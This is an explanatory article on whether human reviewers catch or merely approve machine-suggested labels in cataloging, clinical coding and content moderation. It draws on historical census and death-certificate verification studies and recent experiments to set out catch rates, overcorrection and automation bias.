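# Do Human Reviewers Catch or Merely Approve Machine Errors in Routine Classification Work?

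## How people review machine suggestions, and how to tell checking from rubber-stamping

In human review of machine classification, software proposes a label for an item, and a person accepts, changes or rejects this *machine suggestion*. Library catalogers work this way when they choose subject headings, hospital coders when they turn a patient's record into standard codes, and moderators when they decide whether a post breaks a social network's rules.

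The reviewer is there mainly to stop wrong suggestions. It is hard to tell from outside whether that happens, because a careful reviewer of good software and a careless reviewer of any software can both approve nearly everything. The careless reviewer is *rubber-stamping*, which means approving suggestions without checking them well enough to notice a wrong one. AI safety researchers face a harder version of this problem called *scalable oversight*, which means supervising AI systems when people cannot check all the output or cannot judge it unaided. Failures to catch errors are easier to measure in routine classification, because a trained person can usually judge a single item given enough time.

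### One item in each of three jobs

*Leave the Judgment to Me*, an essay on AI and subject cataloging, divides the cataloger's task into working out what a book is about and translating that into set terms. In many libraries, these terms come from the Library of Congress Subject Headings, a controlled list that gathers books on one topic under one name.

Software can now draft the result of both steps. In December 2025, OCLC (2025), the nonprofit behind the shared catalog WorldCat, announced AI suggestions of subject headings and classification numbers that appear while a cataloger creates or edits a record. The system uses the names, title and summary to find the most relevant records already in WorldCat, then returns a sorted set of headings and numbers, as OCLC (2026) explained in slides for a meeting of catalogers. The cataloger accepts or ignores them. After testers of a pilot version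 said they wanted to verify the suggestions, OCLC (2025) added a link from each one to the WorldCat record behind it. The link shows that somebody once gave the heading to a similar book, but the cataloger still has to look at the lighthouse book to decide whether the heading fits.

A hospital stay involves more labels, and payment depends on them. *Aligning AI Research with the Needs of Clinical Coding Workflows* (Gan, Rybinski and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual American sequence. Staff add notes and test reports to the patient's electronic record during the stay, and the attending doctor writes a summary at discharge. A clinical coder then assigns codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the standard list of diagnoses. The relevant codes place the stay in a Diagnosis Related Group, which has its own payment rate. Commercial tools now suggest codes to the coder,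 and auditors or auditing software may check the codes afterwards.

If the software proposes the code for pneumonia with no organism specified, but a doctor's note from the third day names the bacterium, a coder who reads only the discharge summary may see nothing wrong with the suggestion. Coders also usually have to judge several suggestions for each patient. In the large American dataset that Gan and colleagues analyzed, more than half of the stays had at least six distinct three-digit codes.

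On social media, software usually acts first. A classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, gives each post a score from 0 to 1, which the Trust & Safety Professional Association describes as the model's confidence that the post is, for instance, hate speech. The company sets thresholds above which it removes the post, shows it to fewer people or sends it to a reviewer. King and Gotimer (2020) write in *How We Review Content* that Facebook's software could remove a post when it rated a violation as nearly certain, and that less certain cases went to people. Meta, Facebook's parent company, orders the reviewers' queue by severity, how fast a post is spreading and how likely it is to violate the rules. The reviewer decides whether the post violates a policy and, if so, marks which one.

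Software can remove a post before any human reviews it. A nudity classifier removed an Instagram post with photographs of breast cancer symptoms, shared for an awareness campaign in Brazil, although Meta's rules allow such images for medical education. *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* describes the case. The paper is by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's decisions. Meta then improved its software's detection of text in images. Over 30 days in early 2023, the change helped send human reviewers 2,500 more posts that the software would previously have removed.

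People now judge a shrinking share of posts. Meta reserves the most complex and high-impact decisions for people, according to its *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, updated in March 2026. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that AI was handling half of the company's review tasks in June 2026 and that Meta planned to raise this to 90% by the end of the year.

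OCLC also uses catalogers' choices to improve its future recommendations, and Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* describes moderators' labels as training material for its classifiers. An error that a reviewer lets through can therefore be used to train the next version of the software.

### Four ways to show a suggestion

OCLC's catalogers pick from a list of suggested headings, and only the headings they select enter the record. A tired cataloger who does nothing therefore adds no machine errors. The weakness is that the list may omit the right heading, and a cataloger who has just picked the best suggestion may not look for a better one.

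The software enters a *pre-filled suggestion* in the record, where it stays unless the reviewer changes it. The way suggestions are presented can therefore change the acceptance rate even when reviewers are equally attentive. If two reviewers do nothing all afternoon, the one who must select suggestions from a list will accept none, and the one with pre-filled entries will accept them all.

A yes/no question requires a response whether or not the reviewer agrees with the machine. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025; final version in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, April 2026) used this format in an experiment with 2,784 participants. They saw a table from a company's report on greenhouse gases and a sentence that gave one figure "according to the AI", and were asked "Is this correct?" In half of the experimental groups, answering no took more effort because participants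 also had to type in the right value, while answering yes took only a click in every group.

When a classifier sorts the queue, the reviewer may see no proposed label, but a post's presence there is itself a suggestion, since the reviewer knows that something about it raised suspicion. Sorting also limits what reviewers can catch. If a post breaks the rules but scores below the threshold for review, and no user report brings it in, no reviewer will see it. Classifiers do miss such posts. The Oversight Board describes one in Polish that used coded phrases to urge transgender people toward suicide, and Meta's automated systems missed the cues.

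### Looking at an item with the answer in view

In all these arrangements, reviewers see the machine's answer, or a hint of it, before forming their own. Checking a label while seeing it is called *dependent verification*. In *independent verification*, a person labels the item again without seeing the first label, and someone compares the two. This costs more because the work is done twice, but it may be worth paying for, since seeing an answer can change what people find.

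Psychologists distinguish *anchoring* from *automation bias*, though the two are easily confused. Anchoring is the influence of a value already seen on later judgement, and it can occur whether the value came from a machine or a colleague. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking the evidence oneself. For example, a coder who reads the record with the suggested pneumonia code in mind is anchored, while one who doesn't open the record because the software is usually right shows automation bias.

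Beck and colleagues take their explanation from a framework that Lyberg and colleagues published in 2012 for dependent verification of coded survey answers. People try to save mental effort and rely on shortcuts, such as a first impression of how good the suggestions are. They are less critical of a source that they like or consider competent. They also expect a system to follow some logic, so they see sense in errors that have none. The same literature also describes the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, which is a distrust of automated decisions that grows once people have seen the machine make a mistake. An averse reviewer may reject good suggestions along with bad ones.

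Reviewers need the skill to spot errors as well as the willingness to look for them. *Deskilling* is the loss of the ability to do a task unaided, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine does most of it. A deskilled coder can study a wrong code for five minutes and still approve it.

### Errors according to whom?

To count errors, researchers need a *reference answer*, the label they treat as correct, which experts usually set. Sometimes nobody would dispute it, as with the order of digits in a figure copied from a table. Much of the work in the three jobs is more open to dispute. Two good catalogers can agree on what the lighthouse book is about but disagree on whether it needs a second heading for engineering. Meta left the Polish post up, but the Oversight Board overturned that decision, so anyone measuring the reviewers' accuracy would have scored the same decision differently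 before and after the ruling.

Gan and colleagues cite a review of thirty-two British studies in which the median accuracy of human clinical coders was 83.2%, with a range from 50% to 98%. Part of that spread reflects differences in what the studies counted. Some counted a code as wrong only if its first three digits were wrong, while most checked four digits, and many of the mistakes are in the fourth. Measured accuracy also depends on how each stay is scored. Suppose the reference answer for a stay has four codes, and the coder gets three of them and adds one that doesn't belong. An exact-match rule counts the whole stay as wrong, while the Jaccard score, which divides the number of codes the two sets share by the number of distinct codes across both, gives three out of five, or 60%.

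Beck and colleagues chose their task because it had objective answers, which experts had set in a two-step process. Even so, 79% of participants rejected the machine's figure for the company BlackBerry, which the experts considered right under the rules. To recognize that it was right, participants had to know the difference between two ways of accounting for emissions from purchased electricity.

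Mistakes in the reference answers distort the results most when the software is accurate. Suppose the machine misclassifies 20 of 1,000 items, and the experts are right about those 20 but wrong about 30 others that the machine classified correctly. The study will record 50 machine errors. A flawless reviewer, who rejects only the 20 real errors, will appear to have caught 40% of the machine's errors.

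### The arithmetic of review

If the reference answers are sound, every decision falls into one of four cells.

| | Suggestion is right | Suggestion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts it | Correct approval | Missed error |
| Reviewer changes or rejects it | Overcorrection | Caught error |

Three rates follow from the table. The *acceptance rate* is the share of all suggestions, right and wrong, that reviewers leave unchanged. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong suggestions that they mark as wrong. Beck and colleagues report its complement, the share of wrong suggestions that people approve, as *undercorrection*. The *overcorrection rate* is the share of right suggestions that reviewers change or reject.

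Let *p* be the machine's error rate, *d* the catch rate and *o* the overcorrection rate. One more quantity is necessary, because noticing an error is only half the job: a coder can see that a code is wrong and replace it with another wrong one. Let *r* be the share of caught errors that the reviewer puts right. Then:

Acceptance rate = (1 − p)(1 − o) + p(1 − d)

Error rate after review = p(1 − dr) + (1 − p)o

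The first formula adds the right and wrong suggestions that the reviewer accepts. In the second, the first term covers wrong suggestions that the reviewer missed or failed to correct, and the last term covers new errors that the reviewer introduced. The second formula assumes that an overcorrected item ends up with a wrong label. If the reviewer only flags items and a colleague relabels them, some correctly labeled items will keep their labels, but rechecking them takes the colleague's time.

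Without any review the error rate would be p. Review therefore reduces errors only if

pdr > (1 − p)o

or in words, if reviewers repair more labels than they spoil.

Suppose two offices each review 1,000 software suggestions and accept 95% of them. In the first, the software is wrong on 50 items, and the reviewers catch every error and approve all 950 correct suggestions. In the second, the software is wrong on 100 items, and the reviewers catch only half of the errors, so they approve all 900 correct suggestions and 50 wrong ones. A manager who looks only at acceptance rates can't tell the offices apart, even though the second has let 50 errors into its records.

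A third office could have the same 95% acceptance rate without checking anything. If its reviewers rejected one suggestion in twenty at random, the rate would be 95% regardless of the software's quality. They would also accept about 95 of every 100 wrong suggestions.

In the second example, the software is good and gets only 2% of items wrong. Reviewers catch half of those errors and correct every one they catch, but they also change 2% of the right suggestions to wrong ones. In 1,000 items, they remove 10 of the 20 original errors and introduce about 20 new ones among the 980 right suggestions. That leaves about 30 errors, 10 more than if nobody had reviewed the items.

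Rearranged, the condition requires the overcorrection rate to stay below dr × p/(1 − p), which is about 1% in this example. When the machine is wrong half the time, p/(1 − p) equals 1, and review helps as long as reviewers repair a larger share of the bad labels than they spoil of the good ones. Software for subject headings was roughly at that level in experiments between 2022 and 2024, when the Library of Congress' *Exploring Computational Description* found machine-generated headings accurate half of the time or less. At an error rate of 10%, the factor falls to one ninth, and at 2% to one forty-ninth. As the software improves, a rate of needless correction that used to be harmless can therefore introduce more errors than the reviewer fixes.

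A missed error and a spoiled label often aren't equally bad, though the analysis so far treats them as if they were. A moderator who leaves up a credible threat does more harm than one who removes a joke. Weighting each kind of error by its harm before adding them up corrects for this, and the conclusion can depend on the ratio of the weights. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) did this for AI models that audit other work, using 1,000 items, half of them flawed. When the auditing model also received a detailed trace of the procedure behind the work, its missed errors fell from 1.4% to zero, but its false alarms on correct work rose from 39% to 60%. With equal weights, the total rose from 202 to 300. The trace reduced total harm only if a missed error was at least about fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm.

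The two rates also tend to move together. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person has to notice cues of a problem among everything else on the screen. In signal detection theory, how well someone can tell good items from bad ones is separate from how readily they raise the alarm. A reviewer who becomes more suspicious but no better at telling good labels from bad will catch more errors and also wrongly change more correct labels. A reviewer who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%, so a catch rate should be reported with the overcorrection rate.

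### Which data would settle the matter

An acceptance rate alone cannot show that reviewers are rubber-stamping, because it depends on how often the machine is wrong, how often reviewers correct its errors, and how often they change correct suggestions. It can be strong evidence when the machine's error rate is measured separately, because reviewers cannot have caught more errors than the number of suggestions they changed. If the software is wrong on 10% of items and reviewers change only 2% of its suggestions, they catch at most a fifth of the errors.

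The speed of an approval is a poor test of whether the reviewer checked the suggestion. An experienced coder may recognize an easy case at a glance and approve it in two seconds. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants spent an average of 55 seconds on the items they judged correctly and the same on the items they got wrong. Total time also had almost no correlation with accuracy. A regression that controlled for participants' age, sex, ethnicity and attitudes to AI did link longer total time to fewer missed errors, but also to more overcorrection. Time may therefore be more informative about groups of reviewers than about individual approvals.

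Agreement between reviewers can also be misleading. If two coders saw the same suggestion and both approved it, they may agree because of the suggestion. Beck and colleagues make this point about earlier studies that took high agreement as a sign of good data.

One way to measure the catch rate directly is to use *seeded errors*, which are wrong suggestions that a supervisor places in the work on purpose. The share that reviewers mark as wrong is the catch rate for errors of that kind. The supervisor should also track known-good suggestions in the same batch to measure the overcorrection rate. Participants in *Bias in the Loop* caught 82% of misspelled figures but only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the accounting rules, so a supervisor who plants only typing mistakes will overestimate how well reviewers catch errors.

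Blind recoding avoids that difficulty by using the machine's real errors. Qualified people label a random sample of finished items without seeing the machine's suggestion or the reviewer's decision. Comparing their labels with both gives estimates of the machine's error rate, the catch rate and the overcorrection rate. These labels are open to the same doubts as other reference answers, so disputed items need a further expert opinion. The method also needs large samples when the machine makes few errors. With an error rate of 2%, a sample of 500 items contains about 10 errors. If reviewers caught 5 of them, the catch rate could plausibly be between about 19% and 81%. If they caught 50 of 100 seeded errors, the range would narrow to roughly 40% to 60%.

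A low catch rate can mean that reviewers didn't look for errors or that they couldn't recognize them. To find out which, a supervisor can give the same reviewers some comparable items with no suggestion attached. If coders pick the right pneumonia code when they work from the record alone, but approve the wrong one when the software proposes it, they had the skill and didn't use it. If they get it wrong both ways, closer review of the suggestions will not help much, and they need training or someone else needs to do the checking.

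## Older studies of clerks checking each other's codes

Decades before AI, statistical agencies measured how well clerks check each other's codes. On a census form, respondents describe their jobs in their own words. One clerk assigns each description a number from a list of occupations, and another may check it. Lyberg (1986), in *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden*, puts the coding for Sweden's 1970 census at more than 300 person-years. The agency hired around 300 temporary coders for each census.

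Error rates of 10% to 20% were not uncommon for occupation and industry, and these errors could cancel out in the published totals. If one clerk codes a miner as a stonecutter and another does the reverse, the totals are still right, but a researcher who uses the file to find miners for a study of lung disease would miss the miner and include the stonecutter. Coding errors can also look like real change. In an early study of Sweden's labor force survey, only 40% of the apparent moves between major occupation groups were real, and the rest were coding errors.

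### How the agencies checked codes

In dependent verification, the second clerk could change the first clerk's code or leave it alone. Independent verification produced two or more separate codes for each form, so the agencies needed a rule for picking the final one. With three coders, they usually took the majority code, whether the coders agreed 3–0 or split 2–1. If all three codes differed, somebody had to make a special decision.

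The US Census Bureau used three coders in this way in 1960. For the 1970 censuses, the American and Swedish agencies started with two coders and called in a third only when they disagreed, since a third vote cannot overturn two matching ones. Keeping the coders independent was awkward with paper forms, because staff had to mask each code after writing it, copy the forms, or put the codes on separate sheets. Lyberg preferred separate sheets, which also suited matching by computer.

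### The Swedish census study

Statistics Sweden had more or less taken dependent verification for granted until evaluation results from the US Census Bureau raised doubts. In 1967 it tested the procedure on forms from its 1965 census that clerks had already coded and verified. Three especially skilled coders, each working alone, recoded samples of these forms. The code at least two of them chose became the reference answer, and an expert decided the cases where all three differed. The researchers compared the reference answers with the clerks' codes from before and after verification.

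| | Relationship to head of household (one digit) | Industry (three digits) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before verification | 19 of 1,147 | 80 of 548 |
| Wrong after verification | 9 | 53 |
| Reduction in errors | 53% | 34% |

These figures come from one of four subsamples, in which most of the original coders were still inexperienced. They are also net reductions in errors, which leave out errors that verifiers caught but corrected wrongly and subtract any correct codes that they changed to wrong ones. The catch rates were therefore at least 53% and 34%.

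The reference answers for industry were also uncertain. The three skilled coders agreed unanimously on only 86% of the forms. When they split 2–1, an original coder who had agreed with the outvoted expert was counted as wrong. Lyberg thinks this probably makes dependent verification look worse than it was. But almost 10% of the industry codes still differed from the reference answer after verification, and a great many of those would have to be unfairly counted errors to explain that rate.

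Verification cost more than 20% as much as the original coding. Lyberg argues that the money was not wasted, because having a control program has a good psychological effect on everyone involved. This is plausible, since people may code more carefully when they know someone will check their work. But the 1967 comparison could not measure the effect, because all the forms came from a census that already had verification.

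### The 50% rule and its limits

Statistics Sweden adopted a rule of thumb that dependent verifiers leave 50% of wrong codes unchanged. That may be a usable average, but the figure varied widely with the type of work. Harris and French (1980), in *A Methodological Study of Quality Control Procedures for Mortality Medical Coding*, reprint results that George Minton, a statistician at the US Census Bureau, published in 1969. His results show the share of defective items that dependent verifiers detected in different operations, mostly from the 1950s and early 1960s.

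| Work under review | Share of defective items detected |
|---|---|
| Matching sample cards to questionnaires | 96–99% |
| Keypunching data cards | 66–97% |
| Typing | 58–78% |
| General coding | 50% |
| Industry and occupation coding | 30% |
| Industry and occupation coding, correction of rejected work | 70% |
| Rounding, coding and typing combined | 10% |

A clerk can check a punched card by comparing it with the form. An occupation code has no such reference, so the clerk has to work out the right code again. The clerk can avoid that effort by accepting the code already on the form. Harris, in *An Overview of the Quality Control Program*, likewise reports that dependent verification works better for items such as age and sex than for medical codes. In some of the studies he cites, verifiers agreed with as many as 70% of the wrong codes and almost never changed a right one.

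In industry and occupation coding, verifiers found 30% of the faulty codes in ordinary sample checks but 70% when they were correcting work that had failed inspection. They may have looked harder because they knew the work was bad, although the rejected work could also have contained more obvious errors.

Missed errors also distort the figures that managers use to decide whether to accept a batch. Suppose inspectors check 90 items from a batch and accept it if they find no more than 7 errors. Harris shows that when 14% of the codes are wrong, inspectors who notice every error will accept the batch about 5% of the time, while inspectors who miss half of them will accept it about 71% of the time. The agency would then have a record of inspection and a low measured error rate for a batch it should have sent back.

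### Putting the better coder first

Agencies usually gave the original coding to weaker staff and had the best coders verify it. Lyberg argues for the reverse. Suppose two equally large groups of coders have error rates of 10% and 20%, and either group corrects half of the errors when verifying the other's work. If the weaker group codes first, verification reduces the error rate from 20% to 10%. If the better group codes first, verification reduces it from 10% to 5%, with the same people doing the same amount of work.

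The argument depends on both groups catching a similar share of errors. Lyberg writes that this share depends on the verifier's skill, but that evaluation studies found it rather stable. In the example, if the weaker coders catch 50% of errors, the better ones would have to catch more than 75% for the usual order to leave fewer errors. Even if the weaker coders caught nothing, having the better group code first would leave a 10% error rate, the same as the usual order.

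The calculation does not include overcorrection, and weaker verifiers might change some correct codes to wrong ones. They would have to do this to about one correct code in eighteen to cancel the advantage, far more than the studies of dependent verifiers found. Planners suggested having the less able staff check the more able for both the 1965 and the 1970 census, but Lyberg reports a "psychological resistance among management", probably because the arrangement felt odd.

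### Six coders for every death certificate

The most detailed study of the period concerned causes of death. The US National Center for Health Statistics coded the medical conditions on almost two million death certificates a year. For the 1970 data it introduced three-way independent verification. A production coder coded every certificate in a lot of 2,000 to 4,000, and two other coders separately coded a 10% sample of the lot. A computer compared the three sets of codes and took the majority code as correct. If the production coder's error rate in the sample was above 5%, a fourth coder recoded the entire lot.

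To find out how accurate such error rates were, Harris and French took the samples from 30 of the 472 lots that the center had processed between July 1974 and March 1975. These samples contained 8,973 certificates with about 27,700 codes. They kept the work of the original three coders and added three more people for each certificate. A dependent verifier saw the production coder's codes, one expert saw the codes of the production coder and one of the sample coders, and another expert saw nobody's codes. Both experts could enter alternative codes if they thought a certificate allowed more than one answer.

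| Method of checking | Estimated error rate of the production coders |
|---|---|
| Blind expert, adjusted for the expert's own errors | 4.27% |
| Three-way independent coding | 3.75% |
| Dependent verifier, adjusted for a change in procedure | 3.67% |
| Expert settling disagreements between two coders | 3.05% |

Harris and French treat 4.27% as the best estimate of the true error rate. The blind experts' raw figure was 5.37%, but this included 303 errors that they had charged wrongly. When the two experts disagreed, Harris and French counted one of them as mistaken if at least three of the other four coders had entered the other expert's code. The lowest estimate, 3.05%, counts only codes on which the two earlier coders had disagreed, because an adjudicator in normal work would see only those and would miss any mistake that both coders had made.

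Before adjustment, the dependent verifiers put the error rate at 4.24%, almost exactly the blind experts' figure, because their two kinds of mistake nearly cancelled out. They caught 811 of the production coders' 1,180 errors (69%) and missed 369, but they also marked 357 correct codes as wrong, an overcorrection rate of about 1.3%. A manager who compared only the error rates would have thought the verifiers almost perfect.

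The overcorrections would have greatly reduced the benefit of review. If the center had adopted all the verifiers' codes, and every caught error had ended up right, the number of errors would have fallen from 1,180 to 726, a reduction of only 38%. This figure probably understates the benefit, because some of the 357 changes replaced one acceptable code with another. Under the center's earlier rules, verifiers could make such a change without charging the production coder with an error. Harris and French estimate that such changes account for 156 of the charges, and subtracting them gives the 3.67% in the table. If those 156 changes did no harm, the reduction in errors would be 52%.

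### Why these verifiers did well

Catching 69% of errors was a good result, since medical coding is at least as complex as the industry and occupation coding in which Minton's verifiers caught 30%. Harris and French attribute the result largely to the conditions of the study. The verifiers were among the center's best coders, they knew that others would examine their work closely, and they were under no time pressure.

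Verifiers had less reason to make an effort in ordinary work. When the center used dependent verification for its 1973 data, hardly anyone reviewed the verifiers, and coders could earn significant cash awards for processing more records than average. Agreeing was also quicker, because a verifier had to retype only the records that needed a change. The production error rate was estimated at 2.5% that year. In 1974, with almost the same staff and instructions, three-way independent coding gave an estimate of 3.2%. It seems more likely that the 1973 verifiers let errors pass than that the coders became worse in a year.

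An older experiment, reported by A. J. McKeon in a 1959 paper, supports the same conclusion. McKeon planted errors in work awaiting verification and counted how many remained afterwards. Once the verifiers learned that somebody was planting errors, the number they missed fell by more than half. Their skill had not changed, so inattention accounted for that share of the missed errors.

Harris and French doubt that an agency could maintain the favorable conditions in daily work. Agencies often choose dependent verification because they are in a hurry, so verifiers can't take their time. Reviewing the verifiers' work takes another coder, which uses up the savings. The best coders are also more useful doing the original coding, as Lyberg argued too.

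### What a majority can get wrong

Independent coding keeps coders from being influenced by a code they can see, but they can still make the same mistake. In the death-certificate study, the majority code was right about 98% of the time overall, but only about 80% of the time when the coders had split 2–1. Lyberg repeats an example that Harris gave in 1974, in which coders are instructed to enter 111 for a certain diagnosis, and a further instruction is to change it to 123 if a second diagnosis is also present. If two coders stop reading too early, they outvote the one who read on, and the careful coder's correct code is counted as an error.

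The American figures give a rough idea of how often two coders agree on a wrong code. On full review, experts who saw two earlier sets of codes charged the production coders with about 1,135 errors. Of these, 852 were on codes where the two sets differed, leaving about 280 where they agreed. Harris and French judged 140 of the experts' charges mistaken, but even if all of those were among the 280, at least 140 shared errors would remain. If each coder had independently been wrong on 4.27% of the codes, both would have been wrong on only about 50, and not always with the same wrong code.

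The overlap arises partly because some certificates are hard for any coder, such as those with illegible handwriting, and partly because coders share instructions. When Statistics Sweden traced the causes of industry coding errors in its labor force survey, it could attribute only about 24% entirely to the coder. Most of the others came from the code list or the aids used with it, and a second coder would have had the same list and aids.

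Despite these faults, both agencies came to prefer independent verification and looked for ways to make it cheaper. In 1982 the American center dropped the third coder from its main medical coding operations, after calculating that two coders would agree on more than 93% of codes and that an adjudicator could settle the rest. Harris reports that this change and smaller samples together cut the resources spent on measuring quality by 75%. With the smaller samples, however, a lot with a 10% error rate had a 30% chance of being accepted, up from almost none under the old plan.

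### Replacing the first clerk with a machine

Both agencies already used software to assign codes, but not to suggest codes for people to approve. For Sweden's 1978 survey of household spending, a program looked up each purchase in a dictionary. It coded 65% of the purchases, with an error rate below 1%, and left the rest to clerks. The American center's program selected the underlying cause of death from the codes on a death certificate. It handled about 95% of certificates, and trained coders did the rest. The center did not routinely verify the program's choices, because it had tested the process and considered it accurate enough.

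Reviewers miss many errors when they can see the code they are checking, and this is the finding that carries over most directly to machine suggestions. Verifiers missed errors in codes written by colleagues, so the effect doesn't require any special faith in computers. The verifier who had to retype only the records she changed also had much the same incentive as a reviewer of pre-filled suggestions. Beck and colleagues adapted this line of work to machine suggestions in the experiment described earlier.

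Verifiers' trust in the source of a code may change the size of the effect, but these studies don't show in which direction. The verifiers knew that their colleagues made mistakes and that some were better than others. People reviewing software may trust it too much (automation bias) or too little (algorithm aversion), and none of the studies tested for either by attributing the same codes to different sources. Lyberg's defense of the cost of verification is also weaker when software assigns the first code, because the prospect of a check does not make software more careful.

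His argument about order still applies. If the software makes fewer errors than the staff, it should code first. If it makes more, as with the subject headings that the Library of Congress tested, the same arithmetic suggests that the cataloger should assign headings first and the software should check them. This also lets the cataloger form a judgement before seeing the machine's. The condition about catch rates matters more here than it did among clerks, because software and people may differ far more in how well they catch errors than two groups of coders from the same office.

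A person and a program may fail on different items, which would make them a better pair than two clerks trained from the same manual. But a program trained on past human codes may repeat the clerks' mistakes, and a second copy of the same program would add nothing. Software also tends to repeat an error wherever the same wording comes up. Random coding errors partly cancel in the totals, but Lyberg warns that systematic ones can seriously distort them. However, one repair can fix every later case. The Swedish team used 17 versions of its dictionary over 33 rounds of coding, adding some of the descriptions that earlier versions had failed to match.

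The number of items affects what an agency can do once it finds a problem. The American center expected a verifier to code 425 certificates a day, so one person could redo a failed lot of 3,000 in about seven working days. When software labels millions of items, people can recode a random sample blind, as some organizations do today, but they can't redo everything. The agency has to repair the software, restrict it to the cases it handles well, or accept the errors.

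## Experiments with people shown machine labels

The clerks in those older studies checked codes they knew a colleague had written. In newer experiments, the suggestions come from a machine, or from researchers posing as one so that they can decide beforehand which suggestions will be wrong. A few experiments also have some people label the same items without suggestions, to show what the suggestions changed.

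Beck and colleagues told their participants, American workers on the online platform Prolific, that an AI had extracted the emissions figures. The researchers had actually written every suggestion by hand, modeling the incorrect ones on mistakes that language models had made with such tables. After a tutorial and two examples, each participant judged the suggestions for ten tables. Everyone saw the same three tables first, with suggestions that were all correct or all incorrect, depending on the group. The results come from the other seven tables, which had four incorrect suggestions and three correct ones in random order.

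### Some errors are much easier to catch

Companies report direct emissions (Scope 1) separately from those of purchased electricity (Scope 2) and other indirect emissions (Scope 3). A suggested figure could therefore appear in the table but belong to the wrong year or scope, or break one of the rules about which figures count.

| Error in the suggested figure | Share of participants who caught it |
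|---|---|
| Misspelled value, such as a confused digit | 82% |
| Value from the wrong cell (another year or scope) | about 77% |
| Value that breaks a definition rule | 31% |

Participants could find a mistyped value by comparing two numbers, much as the census clerks compared punched cards with forms. Nearly one in five still missed it, and ignorance of the subject can't explain that. Finding a value from the wrong cell took a little more reading. To catch the last kind of error, participants had to understand the rules. Less than a third caught it, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen.

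Because of these differences, reviewers' overall catch rate can fall as software improves. Suppose a program makes 100 errors, half of them misspellings and half violations of a rule. Reviewers with the catch rates above would find about 57. If developers then remove 90% of the misspellings, 55 errors remain, nearly all of them rule violations. The same reviewers, working exactly as before, would find about 20 of these, so their catch rate would fall from 57% to 36%.

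The experiment is less informative about overcorrection because it included only three right suggestions, and most participants wrongly rejected one of them, the BlackBerry figure. If the four wrong suggestions were one misspelling, one wrong year, one wrong scope and one broken rule, the overall accuracy of about 67% implies an overcorrection rate of roughly a third. The BlackBerry table alone would account for about four fifths of the overcorrection.

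### Typing, pay, first impressions and attitudes

Participants who had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion rejected fewer of them. They missed more errors, which Beck and colleagues emphasize in their *Harvard Data Science Review* abstract, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Accuracy was 68% with the typing requirement and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared in a regression that controlled for participants' characteristics.

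So the extra work made people less likely to flag a figure as wrong, with no sign that it made them worse at telling right figures from wrong ones. This could still harm an office if missed errors do more damage than needless corrections. Beck and colleagues suggest having some people only judge the suggestions and others correct the ones flagged. Rejecting a suggestion would then take no more effort than approving it.

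Participants who were shown wrong suggestions for the first three tables were about as likely to trust the next seven suggestions as those who were shown right ones. They may have judged each table separately, or they may have arrived with a settled opinion of AI. A simpler possibility is that they overlooked the early errors and so had no reason to think badly of the machine, since Beck and colleagues describe no feedback after each answer. The finding may not apply to a cataloger who works with the same software for a year and hears about its mistakes from colleagues.

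A bonus didn't help either. Half the participants read that the most accurate tenth would receive £0.75 on top of the £1.95 for the task. For someone with an average chance of winning, the bonus was worth 7.5p. Beck and colleagues think the prize may have been too small or seemed too hard to win, but they also suspect that people were already doing their best and that the tables were hard. McKeon's verifiers, by contrast, were able to pay closer attention, and did so once they knew about the planted errors.

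Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation in what looked like an unrelated survey. The half who viewed AI less favorably caught more errors and, although they also rejected more correct suggestions, were more accurate overall. The participants who had not taken the survey, who made up most of the sample, performed like the half who viewed AI more favorably. Beck and colleagues regard them as typical of people recruited on such a platform.

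This result does not show that an office should hire skeptics. Researchers cannot assign attitudes at random, so the skeptics may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they read. They also had an advantage in this task because four of the seven suggestions were wrong. Rejecting every suggestion would have scored 57%, compared with 43% for accepting every one. When software is wrong 2% of the time, readiness to reject its suggestions is much more likely to reduce accuracy than to improve it.

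### How far a suggestion moves the label

All of Beck and colleagues' participants saw suggestions, so nobody knows how many would have made the same mistakes without them. Someone who didn't understand the rule might have copied the same wrong figure from the table anyway.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) included the missing group, workers who saw no machine labels. Crowd workers labeled 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, using a list of 20 themes that community workers had drawn up. Five crowd workers labeled each quote, choosing as many themes as applied. The unassisted group saw only the quote. Other groups also saw the themes that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, had chosen, either as a list of suggested tags, as the same list attributed to AI, or as labels already highlighted on the form. Including further runs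 with another model and with conversations from Boston, the published version covers 350 workers and 7,000 annotations.

The researchers then measured what share of GPT-4's labels the workers had also assigned. That share depends on how many of the five workers had to agree before a label counted.

| Workers who had to agree | No suggestions shown | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
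| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of showing the labels. Highlighting the labels on the form produced the highest rate of unanimous agreement, 38%, as one would expect from a pre-filled suggestion. When the suggestions came from Meta's Llama 3.1 instead, 65% of them received majority agreement.

Unassisted workers found only four quotes in which somebody had based a decision about vaccination on data, fewer than for any other personal motive. Workers who saw GPT-4's list found 19, which tied for second place. Officials planning a health campaign could draw opposite conclusions from the two sets of labels, even though people had approved both.

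The suggestions did not save time. Workers spent an average of 54 seconds on a quote without them, 66 seconds with highlighted labels and about 78 seconds with a list. Part of the increase may be because only the assisted groups had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Assisted workers reported more confidence and a better understanding of the task, but they failed the built-in comprehension questions about as often as unassisted workers, so a reviewer's confidence is poor evidence that the reviewer checked anything.

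A much smaller comparison points the other way. Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025), in *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, had two annotators decide which of 24 emotions and tones applied to Polish texts. For the first 40 texts, the annotators saw a language model's labels and corrected them. Their agreement with each other and with the model was between 70% and 80%. Without the labels, agreement fell only slightly, but the work took about 50% longer. The researchers decided that showing the labels was better and did so for another 160 texts.

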